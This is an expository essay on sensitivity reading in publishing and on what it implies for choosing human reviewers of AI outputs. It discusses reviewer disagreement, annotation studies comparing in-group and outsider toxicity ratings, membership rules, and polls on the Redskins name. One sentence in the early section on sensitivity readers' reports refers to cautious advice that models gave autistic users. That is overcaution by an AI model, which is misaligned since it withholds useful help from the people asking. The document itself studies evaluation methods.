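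A brief can also lead people to find faults. Adam Szetela, who studies publishing, ran an experiment at Cornell University in which people read famous poems with the poets' names changed. Hess reports in *The Grifters Who Plundered Publishing* that participants whom Szetela had primed to look for sexism, racism or homophobia were ten times more likely to find it. In one test, 156 participants read "A Supermarket in California", by the gay poet Allen Ginsberg. They also saw two sentences of invented criticism that called the poem homophobic, and learned that their answers might be shared online. 42% judged the poem homophobic. The participants were not sensitivity readers, and a gay poet can write lines that other gay men dislike, but the result is a good reason not to tell reviewers in advance what is wrong with an item.

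Two working readers told Salon (2023) that after reading the manuscript and taking notes, they write up their findings, questions and ideas. Harleston thinks the reader should not only point out a fault but also explain the history behind it and suggest an alternative. Sangu Mandanna, a novelist and sensitivity reader, often flags phrases such as "eyes like jewels". Authors mean them as compliments, but Mandanna objects that the same authors would never use them for their white characters. Without that explanation, an author might take the comment for a quibble about style, because the fault is in a pattern across sentences, as it was in the cautious advice that models gave autistic users.

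Writing in the Margins recommended a starting rate of $250 per manuscript, and sensitivity readers expect more for extra rounds of review. Some authors exchange services instead of paying.

The reader cannot make the author change anything. By her own estimate, Albertalli chose to act on all of her readers' serious suggestions and 90% of the minor ones for her next novel, *The Upside of Unrequited*. The author also remains responsible for the book. Mandanna calls readers "a resource, not a shield", objecting to the way some authors have tried to blame their sensitivity readers when critics attacked a portrayal.

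### When readers disagree

Albertalli had 12 sensitivity readers for *The Upside of Unrequited*, who together shared many of its characters' identities. The heroine is Jewish, as Albertalli is, and a Jewish reader remarked on something in the book that did not match her experience. Neither woman was necessarily wrong, since there is more than one way to be Jewish. Mandanna had a similar disagreement with an author when she flagged a detail about India that did not match her experience of the country. They agreed to keep it because it was true to the author's experience.

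A conversation was enough in Mandanna's case because the author could vouch for the detail. The British writer Kate Clanchy had a harder time. Critics had accused her memoir of teaching, *Some Kids I Taught and What They Taught Me*, of racism and ableism. In 2021 her publisher, Picador, commissioned several sensitivity reports on a revised version. In *Infraction Level One*, her 2022 account of the reports for UnHerd, Clanchy writes that the readers "contradict each other freely" and that some passages drew both praise and disapproval.

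Clanchy was the author under criticism, and she chose which comments to quote, so her account is not neutral. She gives few details of the contradictions, but her description of the reports suggests why they were hard to reconcile. One was a written report, another a spreadsheet, another a list of headings, and more than one graded "infractions" from 1 to 3. One reader objected to single words, such as "handicap" in the sense of "impede", while others wanted whole chapters revised. The readers did not state their areas of expertise, so Clanchy had to infer them. When two readers disagreed, she could not easily tell whether they had different experience or had answered different questions.

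All the readers objected to one passage. In it, Clanchy describes taking a former student, who had just come out, to a gay club in 1992 and telling him always to use a condom and never to get AIDS. One report graded the passage a level 2 infraction. Clanchy responds that many people were dying of AIDS then and that she would have urged any young person to use condoms. Even though the readers agreed, they could all have misjudged the passage if, as Clanchy believes, they applied present-day standards to a conversation from 1992.

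The readers also advised against republishing the book. According to Clanchy, their reason was that she had not reflected enough on why people felt harmed. This was a judgement of her, so she could not have answered it by revising the text. She and Picador parted, and Swift Press published the version she had sent to the readers, with none of their suggestions.

The usual advice in publishing is to hire several readers. Harleston and Cárdenas both recommend considering this because one person cannot speak for a whole community, and Lee & Low may use several for a particularly controversial subject. Riptide, a publisher of queer fiction, required authors writing outside their own identities to use one reader before submitting a manuscript, and Riptide then sent it to a second. None of them offers a rule for resolving disagreements between readers, so the author or publisher has to choose.

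Albertalli suggests that authors get a second opinion before rejecting a recommendation from someone who has lived a character's experience. This helps keep authors from rejecting advice out of pride. But authors who seek second opinions only on comments they dislike won't find out when a comment they like is wrong, and they can keep asking until someone agrees with them.

Using more sensitivity readers does not guarantee a good reception either. Many read Laura Moriarty's *American Heart* before publication, and it still drew heavy criticism.

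Even a sensitivity reader can write a book that others find offensive. PEN America's *Booklash* recounts that Kosoko Jackson, who had done such work, argued on Twitter in 2018 that Black people should write stories about the civil rights movement and gay men should write those about boys in the AIDS epidemic. The following year, a user of the review site Goodreads condemned Jackson's forthcoming novel, *A Place for Wolves*. It was set during the Kosovo War and had an Albanian Muslim villain, although Serbs had targeted Albanian Muslims in that war. After the complaints, the novel never came out. Checking manuscripts about one group does not teach someone about another group's war. Complaints on a website also don't show how many Albanian Muslims would have shared them.

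### Interviews with readers and publishers

Sarah Brouillette interviewed sensitivity readers for *Activism for Introverts* (2023), which describes them as a largely hidden and underpaid workforce. The readers saw their work as emotional labour, which means managing one's feelings as part of a job. They found it poorly paid but rewarding in other ways. *Imagining and Reimagining Emotional Labour*, the introduction to the article's journal issue, describes sensitivity reading as both exploitative and "a mode of quiet activism".

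Szetela, by contrast, calculates that a reader could earn between $156,000 and $312,000 a year. To earn the lower figure at $250 per manuscript, a reader would have to review 624 manuscripts a year, or 12 a week. At $500, the fee in Paoletta's invented example, a reader would still have to review six a week. Brouillette's description fits the quoted rates better.

In 2023, Leiwo interviewed three sensitivity readers in Finland, recruited through social media and mailing lists. The sample is tiny, but Leiwo estimates that not many more people do this work in the country. Two of the three said they had sometimes read without pay. One had stopped advertising their services because they were tired of repeatedly explaining racism and homophobia. All three had literary or gender-studies degrees or had worked in editorial, creative or academic jobs, so they were not a cross-section of the groups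 they read for.

The Finnish name for the practice, *kokemuslukeminen*, means "lived experience reading", and two of the interviewees preferred it because they checked for more than respectful wording. They also wanted characters to be believable, and the two aims can conflict. One interviewee said they might advise against a slur even in a scene about bullying. One also said that a story is unconvincing if a character who would say something ugly does not say it. Leiwo did not attribute quotations to individuals, so both remarks could have come from the same person. A publisher that asks only whether a scene is "sensitive" leaves its sensitivity readers to choose between respectful wording and believable characters.

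Szetela's *That Book Is Dangerous!* (2025) draws on dozens of anonymous interviews with agents, editors, authors, executives, librarians and sensitivity readers. The president of a large publishing house described a book by a gay man, written explicitly for other gay men. Wherever it said "gay", the sensitivity reader added other categories, such as "LGBTQ", and the president felt that the book "lost its point". According to The Spectator Australia's *The scourge of the sensitivity reader* (2025), the reader objected to white gay men's place "at the top of the pyramid". She was pursuing her own aim rather than the author's.

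Another sensitivity reader told an author that Black people don't go to national parks. Szetela argues that such advice rests on essentialism, because it treats Black American life as so uniform that one person can describe it for everyone. The example supports the charge against that reader, but the charge does not fit Leiwo's interviewees, one of whom dismissed the idea that all trans people would agree with their corrections.

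The interviews show what people in publishing say anonymously, but not how often such cases occur. Szetela told Publishers Weekly that the interviewees seemed relieved to vent, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to talk. *No Time to Panic*, a critical review in The Massachusetts Review, notes that much of the book concerns young-adult fiction. According to the review, it is an open question whether that field's worries now drive decisions elsewhere in publishing.

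### Editing or censorship

Critics say that sensitivity readers censor books. In Publishers Weekly, the literary agent Jeff Herman describes a client's memoir of serving as a Marine sniper in Vietnam at 17. After the manuscript passed the publisher's editorial and legal checks, one sensitivity reader, whose qualifications the publisher did not disclose, wrote five pages of complaints about how the men fought and talked. The publisher allowed no appeal and threatened to end the contract, so the author complied. Herman accepts that sensitivity reads can help authors remove needless offence, but thinks this one sanitized the author's account of the war.

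Defenders reply that sensitivity reading is a kind of editing. The scholar E. E. Lawrence, whose work Leiwo cites, describes it as a dialogue that produces criticism rather than demands. Stacy Whitman, a publisher at Lee & Low, asks whether authors accuse their editors of censorship when the editors request changes. The comparison is fair if the author can refuse. Herman's client could not, because the publisher had made the report a condition of the contract. Calling readers advisers therefore does not guarantee that the author can refuse, since whoever commissions the report decides how much power it has.

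Rosenfield (2023) has another reason for rejecting the comparison with editing. She observes that authors who praise sensitivity reading talk less about the quality of the story than about the morality of the person telling it. The advice against republishing Clanchy's memoir fits that description. However, Leiwo's interviewees considered stereotypes a literary fault as well as a moral one, because a story built on them is boring. By that standard, Albertalli received ordinary editing when a bisexual reader told her that her narrator announced being straight too insistently. Albertalli agreed that the line sounded false and reshaped the scene.

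### From one manuscript to many outputs

Developers can ask reviewers for written reports, as publishers do. Clanchy could answer the objection to her remark about AIDS, and the author whom Mandanna advised could defend the detail about India, because the sensitivity readers had explained their objections. A low rating alone would have given neither author an objection to answer. Developers can also choose reviewers who have had the specific experience an item describes, as careful publishers do, and record that experience beside each comment so that nobody has to infer it.

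An AI developer can also treat reviews as not binding, as publishers do with sensitivity readers' reports, as long as it describes the reviews as advice. Reviewers should know beforehand whether the developer may ignore what they say.

Other parts of the practice depend on having one manuscript and one author. A novelist can keep an unusual detail about India because she lived it and the book is openly one person's story. A chatbot has no personal experience of India to justify the detail, and it may give the same detail to thousands of people who want to know what India is generally like.

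A sensitivity reader can also read the whole book, while reviewers see only a sample of what a model will write. If one output in 1,000 contains a certain fault, a panel that reads 300 randomly chosen outputs has a 74% chance of missing it, yet a million outputs would contain about 1,000 examples.

The fault is also harder to correct in a model. An author can delete a phrase without changing the rest of the book, but a developer usually has to change the model's instructions or training, which can affect outputs that no reviewer has seen. The reader who added other categories wherever the author wrote "gay" could spoil only one book. If a developer made that preference a general rule, any gay man who asked the chatbot about gay men could get an answer about LGBTQ people in general.

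## How far group membership predicts a reviewer's judgement

Publishers match sensitivity readers to manuscripts by identity because they expect a member of the group to notice what an outsider would miss. They can rarely check this because few people read each manuscript. In data annotation, many people can rate the same text, so researchers can measure how much group members' ratings differ from outsiders' and from one another's. Most of the texts are posts and comments that people wrote, but judging them is much like judging a model's outputs.

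### Members compared with outsiders

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) reports an early, large comparison by researchers at Google. They had a contractor recruit three pools of American reviewers aged 18 to 35. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and a control pool was neither. Five reviewers from each pool rated each of 25,500 comments from news sites, for a total of 382,500 ratings. The researchers chose the comments so that a third mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and a third mentioned neither. Reviewers scored each comment for toxicity, meaning rudeness or disrespect likely to make people leave a discussion, and separately for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity.

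The pools differed little on average. The odds that a control reviewer called a comment toxic were 0.957 times the odds for an LGBTQ reviewer. If LGBTQ reviewers called 20% of comments toxic, that ratio would put the control pool at 19.3%. The control and African American pools showed no statistically significant difference in toxicity ratings. They differed more on threats, where the control pool's odds of seeing one were 0.714 times those of the African American pool. Control reviewers were slightly more likely than African American reviewers to see an insult.

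These averages are small partly because differences on individual comments cancel out. On about 12% of comments, an in-group pool's mean toxicity score differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale, and it was higher about as often as it was lower. One commenter wrote, sarcastically, that a suspect was "not brown enough for ya to be labeled a terrorist". All five control reviewers called this toxic, but none of the five African American reviewers did. The pattern was reversed for a comment that remarked, with feigned innocence, that a news story had left out that the killer was black and the victims white.

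Some of the 12% must be due to chance, because panels of five are small. If individual ratings of a comment had a standard deviation of one point, two panels drawn from the same pool would also differ by a point or more over a tenth of the time. A better sign that membership matters is that 71% of comments with a large gap between pools mentioned an identity, compared with about 49% of comments with no gap. But two-thirds of the comments were in the sample because they mentioned one of the groups, so 71% is only slightly above what a random draw from the sample should give.

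Goyal and colleagues recommend in-group reviewers for comments that mention identity. They also trained a toxicity classifier on each pool's ratings. On HateCheck, a test of hate-speech detection, the classifier trained on LGBTQ ratings scored 0.792, compared with 0.746 for control ratings and 0.709 for African American ratings, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On comments from the news sites, the order was reversed, with the African American classifier first and the LGBTQ classifier last. Those comments already had labels from ordinary reviewers, so a low score there may partly mean that the classifier's ratings differed from outsiders' ratings.

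Outsiders have an obvious disadvantage in judging dialect. For *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected emotion labels on 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of them rich in features of African American English. This dialect has its own grammar, as in "she done left already", where "done" marks a completed action. Twelve reviewers, three of them African Americans who speak the dialect, scored tweets for seven emotions, from absent to strong.

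The in-group reviewers found more of every emotion in both sorts of tweet, except that outsiders saw disgust more often in tweets rich in the dialect. The two sets of labels differed significantly for sadness, anger, fear and disgust. Outsiders also seemed to judge emotion by strong language. The n-word had an average association of 0.29 with the outsiders' emotion labels and 0.17 with the in-group labels. The in-group labels were more strongly associated with the grammatical "done" than with any swearing. Dorn and colleagues suggest that speakers of the dialect may recognize exaggeration for effect where others hear obscenity.

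The choice of reviewers greatly affected evaluations of software. The team used only in-group labels to determine which emotions the dialect tweets expressed. By that standard, SpanEmo, a popular emotion detector, wrongly found anger in 60% of the dialect tweets without anger, compared with 25% of the other tweets without anger.

Ratings from three in-group reviewers are weak evidence about a whole group, and only one or two of them labelled each dialect tweet. The significance tests compared ratings rather than people, so one in-group reviewer who tended to see sadness could produce an apparent difference between the groups. The in-group reviewers did agree with one another about anger more than the outsiders did, with an average agreement score of 0.71 compared with 0.50, which suggests shared knowledge. But the in-group average comes from only three pairs of reviewers, and both groups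 scored 0.50 on joy.

### Twenty-one reviewers and three slurs

In-group reviewers seem well suited to judging reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of the insulted group have taken over to express solidarity or pride. Moderation software often mistakes these words for abuse. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked members of the groups concerned to judge posts containing the n-word, the f-word (here a slur against gay men) or the b-word. They recruited reviewers through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, which are networks for people who work on AI. Each reviewer picked one word that a community of theirs had reclaimed. Six people judged posts containing the f-word, six the n-word and nine the b-word.

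Each of the 21 reviewers rated 100 posts containing their chosen word. The team took the posts from Twitter and existing collections of hate speech, selecting ones that an automatic classifier had scored as either highly toxic or not toxic. Reviewers said whether the word was derogatory, whom it was aimed at, and in what context it appeared, such as a quotation or a joke. They also said whether the use was reclaimed if the writer belonged to the group, either as an expression of pride or as camaraderie that would be unacceptable from outsiders. Finally, they decided whether a moderation system should report the post as hate speech, first if the writer belonged to the group and then if the writer did not.

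The table shows how much they agreed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. This agreement score is interpreted like Fleiss' kappa, and 0.8 counts as high.

| Question | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the use reclaimed, and how? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Is it derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Whom is it aimed at? | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| In what context does it appear? | 0.13 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
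| Report it, if the writer is in-group? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report it, if the writer is an outsider? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

No score exceeds 0.33. (An optional question about a secondary context scored close to zero for all three words.) The distinction between pride and camaraderie was hard to apply, and some reviewers complained about it, so the researchers merged the two into a single "reclaimed" answer. Agreement hardly improved, and for the n-word it fell slightly below zero.

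The reviewers were generally more likely to favour reporting a post when they imagined that an outsider, rather than a member of the group, had written it. The share of answers in favour of reporting rose from 24% to 54% for the n-word, from 29% to 56% for the f-word and from 41% to 56% for the b-word. But the reviewers didn't agree on which posts to report. When they imagined an outsider using the n-word, over half the answers were "report", yet two reviewers were no more likely to pick the same posts than chance would predict. This could happen if some reviewers would report almost any use of the word by an outsider and others very few, in which case they were disagreeing about the word rather than about particular posts.

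Some of the disagreement came from the posts themselves. One post, which used the b-word for women, said they "want a lemonade moment so bad". A reviewer and one of the researchers gave it opposite labels. When they compared notes, one had read it as a reference to Beyoncé, whose album *Lemonade* came out in 2016, and the other had found it nonsensical. In other posts the b-word meant a dog and the f-word meant a cigarette. Reviewers left almost 12% of the required answers about the b-word blank. One reviewer had skipped posts that also contained slurs against groups they did not belong to.

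Interviews with seven of the reviewers suggest other causes. Both people interviewed about the b-word grew up hearing it as misogyny and encountered its reclaimed uses later, through college and social media. Interviewees also said younger speakers reclaim it more than older ones. One person interviewed about the f-word thought the harm came from the speaker's intent and that "any word really" could cause it. An interviewee who grew up in Nigeria had heard other slurs there more often than the n-word. Another thought the form of the n-word ending in "-er" was much more likely to be malicious than the one ending in "-a". A demographic form that records only "Black" or "woman" would miss all of these differences. However, with two or three interviews per word, Chance and colleagues can show that such differences exist but not how much of the disagreement they explain.

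The study's limits may have raised its scores in some ways and lowered them in others. The team recruited only reviewers with some connection to AI research, partly to keep their education and knowledge of the field similar, so the wider communities probably disagree more than these reviewers did. But the reviewers could not see who wrote a post or what it replied to, as readers on social media often can. They also had no training, and some spoke English as a second language. Better conditions would probably have raised the scores. With only six to nine people per word, one unusual reviewer can also shift a score a lot.

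A more basic gap is that nobody from outside the groups rated the posts, so the low scores show that members disagree, but not that outsiders would have judged the posts as well as members did. Outsiders might have agreed with one another more but been wrong more often.

### A gap of twenty points

Members can differ from outsiders on average and still disagree widely among themselves. Suppose 100 members of a group and 100 outsiders judge whether a sentence is insulting:

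| | Insulting | Not insulting |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 60 | 40 |
| Outsiders | 40 | 60 |

The gap of 20 percentage points is far larger than the average gaps in toxicity that Goyal and colleagues found. Majority votes among members and among outsiders would give opposite results. Yet two members picked at random agree only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), four percentage points more often than a member and an outsider, who agree 48% of the time.

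Membership accounts for an equally small share of the variation. If "insulting" counts as 1 and "not insulting" as 0, the overall mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25. Each group's mean is 0.1 from the overall mean, so the variance between the groups is 0.1², or 0.01, which is 4% of the total. The other 96% is variation between people in the same group.

The gap between group members and outsiders is clear with 100 people from each group, but it often disappears with only five from each. In about one in six comparisons of that smaller size, fewer members than outsiders would call the sentence insulting. A developer who ran a single comparison and got that result would conclude that outsiders are the more sensitive group.

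### Reading individuals off an average

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what holds for a group on average explains how an individual in it behaves. Someone commits it if they learn that 60% of members find a sentence insulting and infer that a particular member does. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from earlier research. White reviewers may be more likely on average to label African American English as toxic, but that does not make it true of every white reviewer.

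They then tested how much group membership improves a model's predictions when the model is already trained on each individual's ratings. Their data were 111,780 toxicity ratings of online comments by 5,002 American reviewers, about 22 ratings each. The basic model had a separate component for each reviewer, trained on that person's ratings. A second version added components shared by reviewers of the same gender, age band, level of education or sexual orientation. A third version had the same extra components but assigned people to groups at random, to check whether any gain came from having more components rather than from the real groups.

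The version with real groups did not predict individual ratings significantly better than the basic model or the version with random groups. For women's ratings, the basic model scored 62.23 out of 100, the version with real gender groups 62.25 and the version with random groups 62.41. All three versions predicted men's ratings better, but the real groups did not help there either.

A woman's 22 ratings already reflect whatever her gender contributed to them, so also giving a model her gender adds little. The experiment shows that membership is redundant when individual ratings are available, but membership could still be useful when nothing else is known about a reviewer.

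Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) covered that second case in *Beyond Demographics*. They combined 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people from five collections, on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and the safety of conversations with chatbots. They then trained Llama 3, a small and now old model from Meta, to predict each rating from the text alone, from the text plus the reviewer's age, gender, race and education, or from the text plus an ID number that identified the reviewer without describing them.

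When the model had a reviewer's other ratings and had to predict their rating of a new text, demographic details improved its predictions somewhat. The reviewer's ID number improved them much more, and adding demographic details to the ID number made almost no difference. When the model had none of a reviewer's ratings, demographic details improved its predictions only negligibly over using the text alone.

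The second result suggests that the model hadn't learned how groups such as older women rate, although the first made it look as if it had. The predictions that improved were mainly those for reviewers with a unique combination of personal details. If a collection contains only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her, and the model can use it to reproduce her ratings. Its predictions may then be wrong for the next person who fits the description.

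Few of the comments, tweets and emails in the two experiments were about the reviewers' own groups. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that they would expect group information to help more with texts that refer to the groups studied. A developer reviewing stories about disabled people should therefore not assume that disability matters as little as age or education did in these tests.

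### Why group differences appear in averages

If demographic details barely help to predict a stranger's rating, it is puzzling that researchers keep finding differences between groups. In October 2026, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, offered an explanation. They treat a person's rating *y* of an item as a sum:

*y* = *c* + *δ* + *ε*

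Here *c* is how people in general see the item, *δ* is the shift that goes with the person's demographic profile, and *ε* is what is peculiar to that person. Knowing someone's profile can help predict *δ* but never *ε*. When a model predicts the average rating of *n* people, *ε* contributes *σ*²/*n* to the expected squared error, where *σ*² is the variance of *ε*. This term is largest for one person and shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, because individual peculiarities cancel out, while a shift that the whole group shares does not.

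In the example of the insulting sentence, the group shift is 0.1, or 0.01 when squared, and the variance inside each group is 0.24. For a single reviewer, the individual part is therefore 24 times as large as the group part. Averaging the judgements of 24 members reduces the individual part to the same size as the group part, and averaging 100 makes it clearly smaller, but membership still predicts any one member's judgement no better than before.

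Wang and colleagues measured how far group membership predicts ratings in three collections, including D3CODE, which covers 21 countries, and DICES, which covers conversations with chatbots. No single characteristic, such as race, age or country, accounted for more than 6.2% of the variation in how people rated the same item, and in DICES none accounted for more than 1.7%. Two reviewers agreed on 63% to 71% of items overall, depending on the collection, and belonging to the same group changed that by at most 3.1 percentage points.

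Researchers gave nine language models an item and a reviewer's profile and told them to reason about how the two might interact. As expected, the profile barely changed accuracy on individual ratings, which was 0.588 with it and 0.587 without it. But when the researchers averaged the predictions for everyone who had rated an item, profiles reduced the squared error from 0.191 to 0.128. Part of this improvement had little to do with particular groups. Without profiles, the models too often predicted that nearly everyone would find an item harmless, and adding a profile seems to have led them to predict more disagreement.

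A group's general tendency can also mislead about how a member will judge a particular item. In D3CODE, reviewers from Japan were less likely than others to call posts offensive. But one reviewer from Japan called a post about a historically sensitive subject offensive when most reviewers did not. Lowering that reviewer's expected rating because of the national average would have made the prediction worse.

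The 6.2% is the most that any single characteristic explained, averaged over many items. A combination of characteristics could explain more, and so could group membership on items about the group itself. The findings are also not fully independent of Orlikowski and colleagues' 2025 results, which used ratings from two of the same collections, DICES and POPQUORN, the third collection in Wang and colleagues' study.

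### Choosing people and predicting them

The evidence that group membership helps a developer decide whom to ask is much stronger than the evidence that it predicts what those people will say.

Asking group members is useful even when they disagree. Chance and colleagues compared their reviewers' answers with scores from Perspective API, a Google tool that rates how likely a text is to be abusive. Perspective gave every post containing the n-word a score of at least 0.40 for attacking someone's identity. When the reviewers assumed the writer was Black, they wanted only 24% of the posts reported on average, and the tool's score for a typical post differed by 0.42 from the share of reviewers who would report it. When they assumed the writer was an outsider, the difference fell to 0.14. The tool scored Black people's posts roughly as these reviewers would have judged the same words from somebody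 else. This error appeared in the average across posts, so six reviewers who agreed on very little were enough to reveal it.

African American reviewers of Goyal and colleagues' comments were stricter than outsiders about the remark on the killer's race and more lenient about the sarcastic one. A developer who knew only the reviewers' identities might have expected them to be stricter about anything that mentioned race. The developer needed their ratings to find out which comments they would judge more strictly and which more leniently.

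The same evidence is a reason not to treat a member who gives unusual ratings as a poor representative of the group. If 40% of members do not find a sentence insulting, a member who says it isn't insulting is reporting a common view, and a developer who asked only one member would have a 40% chance of hearing it.

A person's earlier ratings are a better predictor of their future ratings than their demographic profile is. It is more reasonable to use demographic information to forecast the average rating of a large group, because individual differences cancel out, but developers still have to check the forecast against ratings from real members.

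A broad label can be too coarse even for deciding whom to ask. One transgender person whom Chance and colleagues interviewed about the f-word qualified for the panel as a member of the LGBTQIA+ community, but did not use the word. They thought of it as a word that gay men had reclaimed, and of themselves as an outsider to it.

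## Deciding who counts as a member and recruiting reviewers

The transgender reviewer who felt like an outsider to the f-word qualified to judge it because the only requirement was belonging to a community that had reclaimed the word. A stricter requirement, such as being a gay man, would have excluded this reviewer, but also any lesbian or bisexual person who did use the word. The organizers of a review have to decide who qualifies before they recruit anyone, and their decision can change the verdict.

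The simplest rule is self-identification, which counts anyone who says they belong as a member. *Towards participatory speech dataset curation* (Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues, 2026) proposes this rule for collecting recordings of LGBTQIA+ speakers. Proof of membership would be hard to provide, and demanding it could put people at risk. Even writing down a nonbinary speaker's gender reveals that they belong to the group.

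An institution decides formal membership, for example when a tribe enrols a citizen, a doctor diagnoses a condition or a church baptizes someone. Formal membership is easier to check, but the organizer has to accept the institution's criteria. Requiring a diagnosis excludes autistic adults who were never assessed, and requiring baptism includes people who were baptized as babies and never went back to church.

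Organizers can also look for reviewers with a particular experience. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, describes a study of Twitter posts from vulnerable people in Chicago. Community members marked more of the posts as aggressive than student reviewers did, apparently because they wanted to protect their own communities. A form covering age and ethnicity would not have recorded their first-hand knowledge of the setting.

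Another possible test is how strongly people identify with the group or how often they take part in its practices. This screens out people who are members in name only. However, people who identify most strongly may also be the quickest to object to how others portray the group, so requiring strong identification may make negative reviews more likely.

### Parents and other stand-ins

Some group members cannot act as reviewers, including young children and autistic people who cannot communicate their views in any form the organizer can use. A parent, carer or professional may answer for them. A non-autistic parent is still an out-group reviewer under any of these definitions of membership, even if nobody knows the autistic person better.

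In the Autistic Not Weird survey, non-autistic parents and caregivers were more likely to want a cure for their relative than autistic respondents were to want one for themselves. Parents may see autism differently from their children, in which case counting parents' answers as autistic people's answers misstates what autistic people want. The two groups may also have been describing different people, because autistic people who couldn't fill in an online form were missing from the autistic respondents. In that case, leaving the parents out removes the only information about those people.

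An organizer could ask parents and their autistic relatives the same questions. This would show how well parents predict the answers of relatives who can respond, though the result might not apply to relatives who can't.

Professionals make mistakes as stand-ins too. According to Munir and colleagues, academic and clinical experts often overestimate how well people with intellectual disabilities will understand a simplified text. The organizer can instead show the text to its intended readers and ask them what it means. If a stand-in is unavoidable, it is safer to ask what they have observed than what someone else wants. A mother may know that her son leaves the room when it gets loud, but not whether he would want a cure. Organizers should record such answers as a parent's, so that nobody later mistakes them for an autistic person's.

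### Polls about a football team's name

Until 2020, Washington's professional American football team was called the Redskins, a word dictionaries list as a slur. For years, both sides of the argument over the name cited Native Americans' opinions of it.

In 2016, the Washington Post added questions to a national telephone survey that ran weekly for five months. Of more than 25,000 adults surveyed, 504 identified as Native American. Interviewers asked them whether they were enrolled in a tribe and then, about the Washington Redskins' name, "do you find that name offensive or doesn't it bother you?" The Post reported that nine in ten were not offended, in an article republished in The Independent's *Washington Redskins* (2016). The Annenberg Public Policy Center had found the same result from 768 people in a 2004 poll.

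Stephanie Fryberg, a psychologist and member of the Tulalip Tribes, told Washingtonian (2020) that people treated the 2016 poll as the end of the debate, although polls run by Native people had given very different results. For *Unpacking the Mascot Debate* (2020), Fryberg, Eason and colleagues recruited 1,021 self-identified Native American adults online. The participants came from all 50 states and 148 tribes, according to Indian Country Today, and rated their agreement with statements on a seven-point scale. WUSA9, a Washington television station, compared the results with those of the 2016 poll and an online survey the Post released in 2019.

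| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2004 | 768 self-identified Native Americans | 9% offended |
| Washington Post, 2016 | 504 self-identified Native Americans | 9% offended, 90% not bothered |
| Washington Post, 2016 | Those who said they were enrolled in a tribe | 90% not bothered |
| Online survey, 2019 | 500 self-identified Native Americans | 68% not offended |
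| Fryberg and colleagues, 2020 | 1,021 self-identified Native Americans | 49% offended, 38% not bothered |
| Fryberg and colleagues, 2020 | Those who strongly identified as Native American | 57% offended |
| Fryberg and colleagues, 2020 | Those who often took part in tribal practices | 67% offended |

Critics of the 2016 poll said that the Post had asked the wrong people. The journalist Jacqueline Keeler wrote in The Nation that she had 50 first cousins enrolled in two Native nations and that none of them liked the name. The Post's pollster, Scott Clement, told her by email that weighting the answers to match the Native American population had hardly changed the results. Keeler (2016) published his email and her reply as *on ethics in newsroom washington post*. She objected that the sample was a poor match even with weighting. She noted that 54% of the respondents were over 50 and only 76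 people were under 29, and that 25% were college graduates, compared with 9% of Native Americans.

The sample's age and education cannot explain much of the gap between the polls, because every subgroup gave nearly the same answer and changing the subgroups' sizes would barely change the total. In 2016, 91% of respondents under 40 and 85% of college graduates said the name did not offend them.

Another objection was that some respondents were not Native American. Suzan Harjo, who had led the first legal challenge to the team's trademarks, told the Post that she did not accept self-identification. Keeler said the Census Bureau's population estimates are 29% lower than its count of people who report being Native American, and asked whether the same share of the sample should be removed. If 29% of the 504 respondents were not Native American and none of them was offended, the 45 or so people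 who objected to the name would make up 13% of the remaining 358. For that figure to reach 49%, more than four in five respondents would have to be not Native American. Fryberg and colleagues also relied on self-identification, so the objection applies to their survey too.

The questions and the way people answered them probably explain more. When the Post asked whether the word "Redskin" was disrespectful to Native Americans, just over seven in ten said no, so the share who objected could be up to about three times the share who objected when asked about the team. People may complain more readily on a screen than to a stranger on the telephone, and those who join an online study may care more about the subject. Opinions could also have changed in four years. The published percentages do not separate these causes.

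The effect of the membership rule is clearer within the 2020 survey, where everyone answered the same questions at about the same time. Just under half of all respondents who identified as Native American were offended, compared with two-thirds of those who frequently took part in tribal practices. Formal membership is a poor substitute for this kind of information about how people live. Tribal enrolment made no difference in 2016, although Indian Country Today reported that citizens of federally recognized tribes were more likely to object in 2020.

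Frequent participants don't necessarily give the right answer. They may better understand how the word affects people, or the attachment that brings them to ceremonies may also make them quicker to take offence. If the developer wants to know what Native Americans think, leaving out people who seldom take part would bias the answer. But people who attend a ceremony are the obvious choice for checking whether a story describes it correctly. An organizer should decide who counts as a member before seeing any ratings, and record enough about each reviewer to report how a different definition would have changed the results.

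Even reviewers from a perfect sample would answer only the question they were asked. Keeler cites a Stanford study in which Native Americans who said they were comfortable with Native American mascots lost more self-esteem after seeing them than those who objected. If that finding is right, an output can harm reviewers who say it does not offend them.

### Open calls and survey panels

Once the boundary is settled, the organizer has to find people inside it. Four common routes reach different parts of a group:

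| Route | Who is reached | Who is missed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open call through networks | Active, well-connected members | Isolated members and those who keep their membership private | The outlook of one network passes for that of the group |
| Survey panel with quotas | People who have signed up for paid tasks | People without the right device, language or free time | The quotas are full, but some kinds of member are absent |
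| Spokesperson nominated by an organisation | Members whom the organisation consults | Members outside the organisation or at odds with it | One person's mistakes become the standard |
| Test published by an organisation | Its staff and chosen experts | Members who reject its definitions | Models score well by agreeing with the organisation |

An open call can be quick and welcoming. Sheppard and colleagues describe StammerTalk, a project in which speech researchers who stutter asked the online stuttering community for recordings. The researchers accepted anyone who identified as a person who stutters, whatever their age or gender. Participants later said they felt empowered by the work, and community members argued for making the recordings public, though an outside researcher might have assumed they wanted the strictest privacy.

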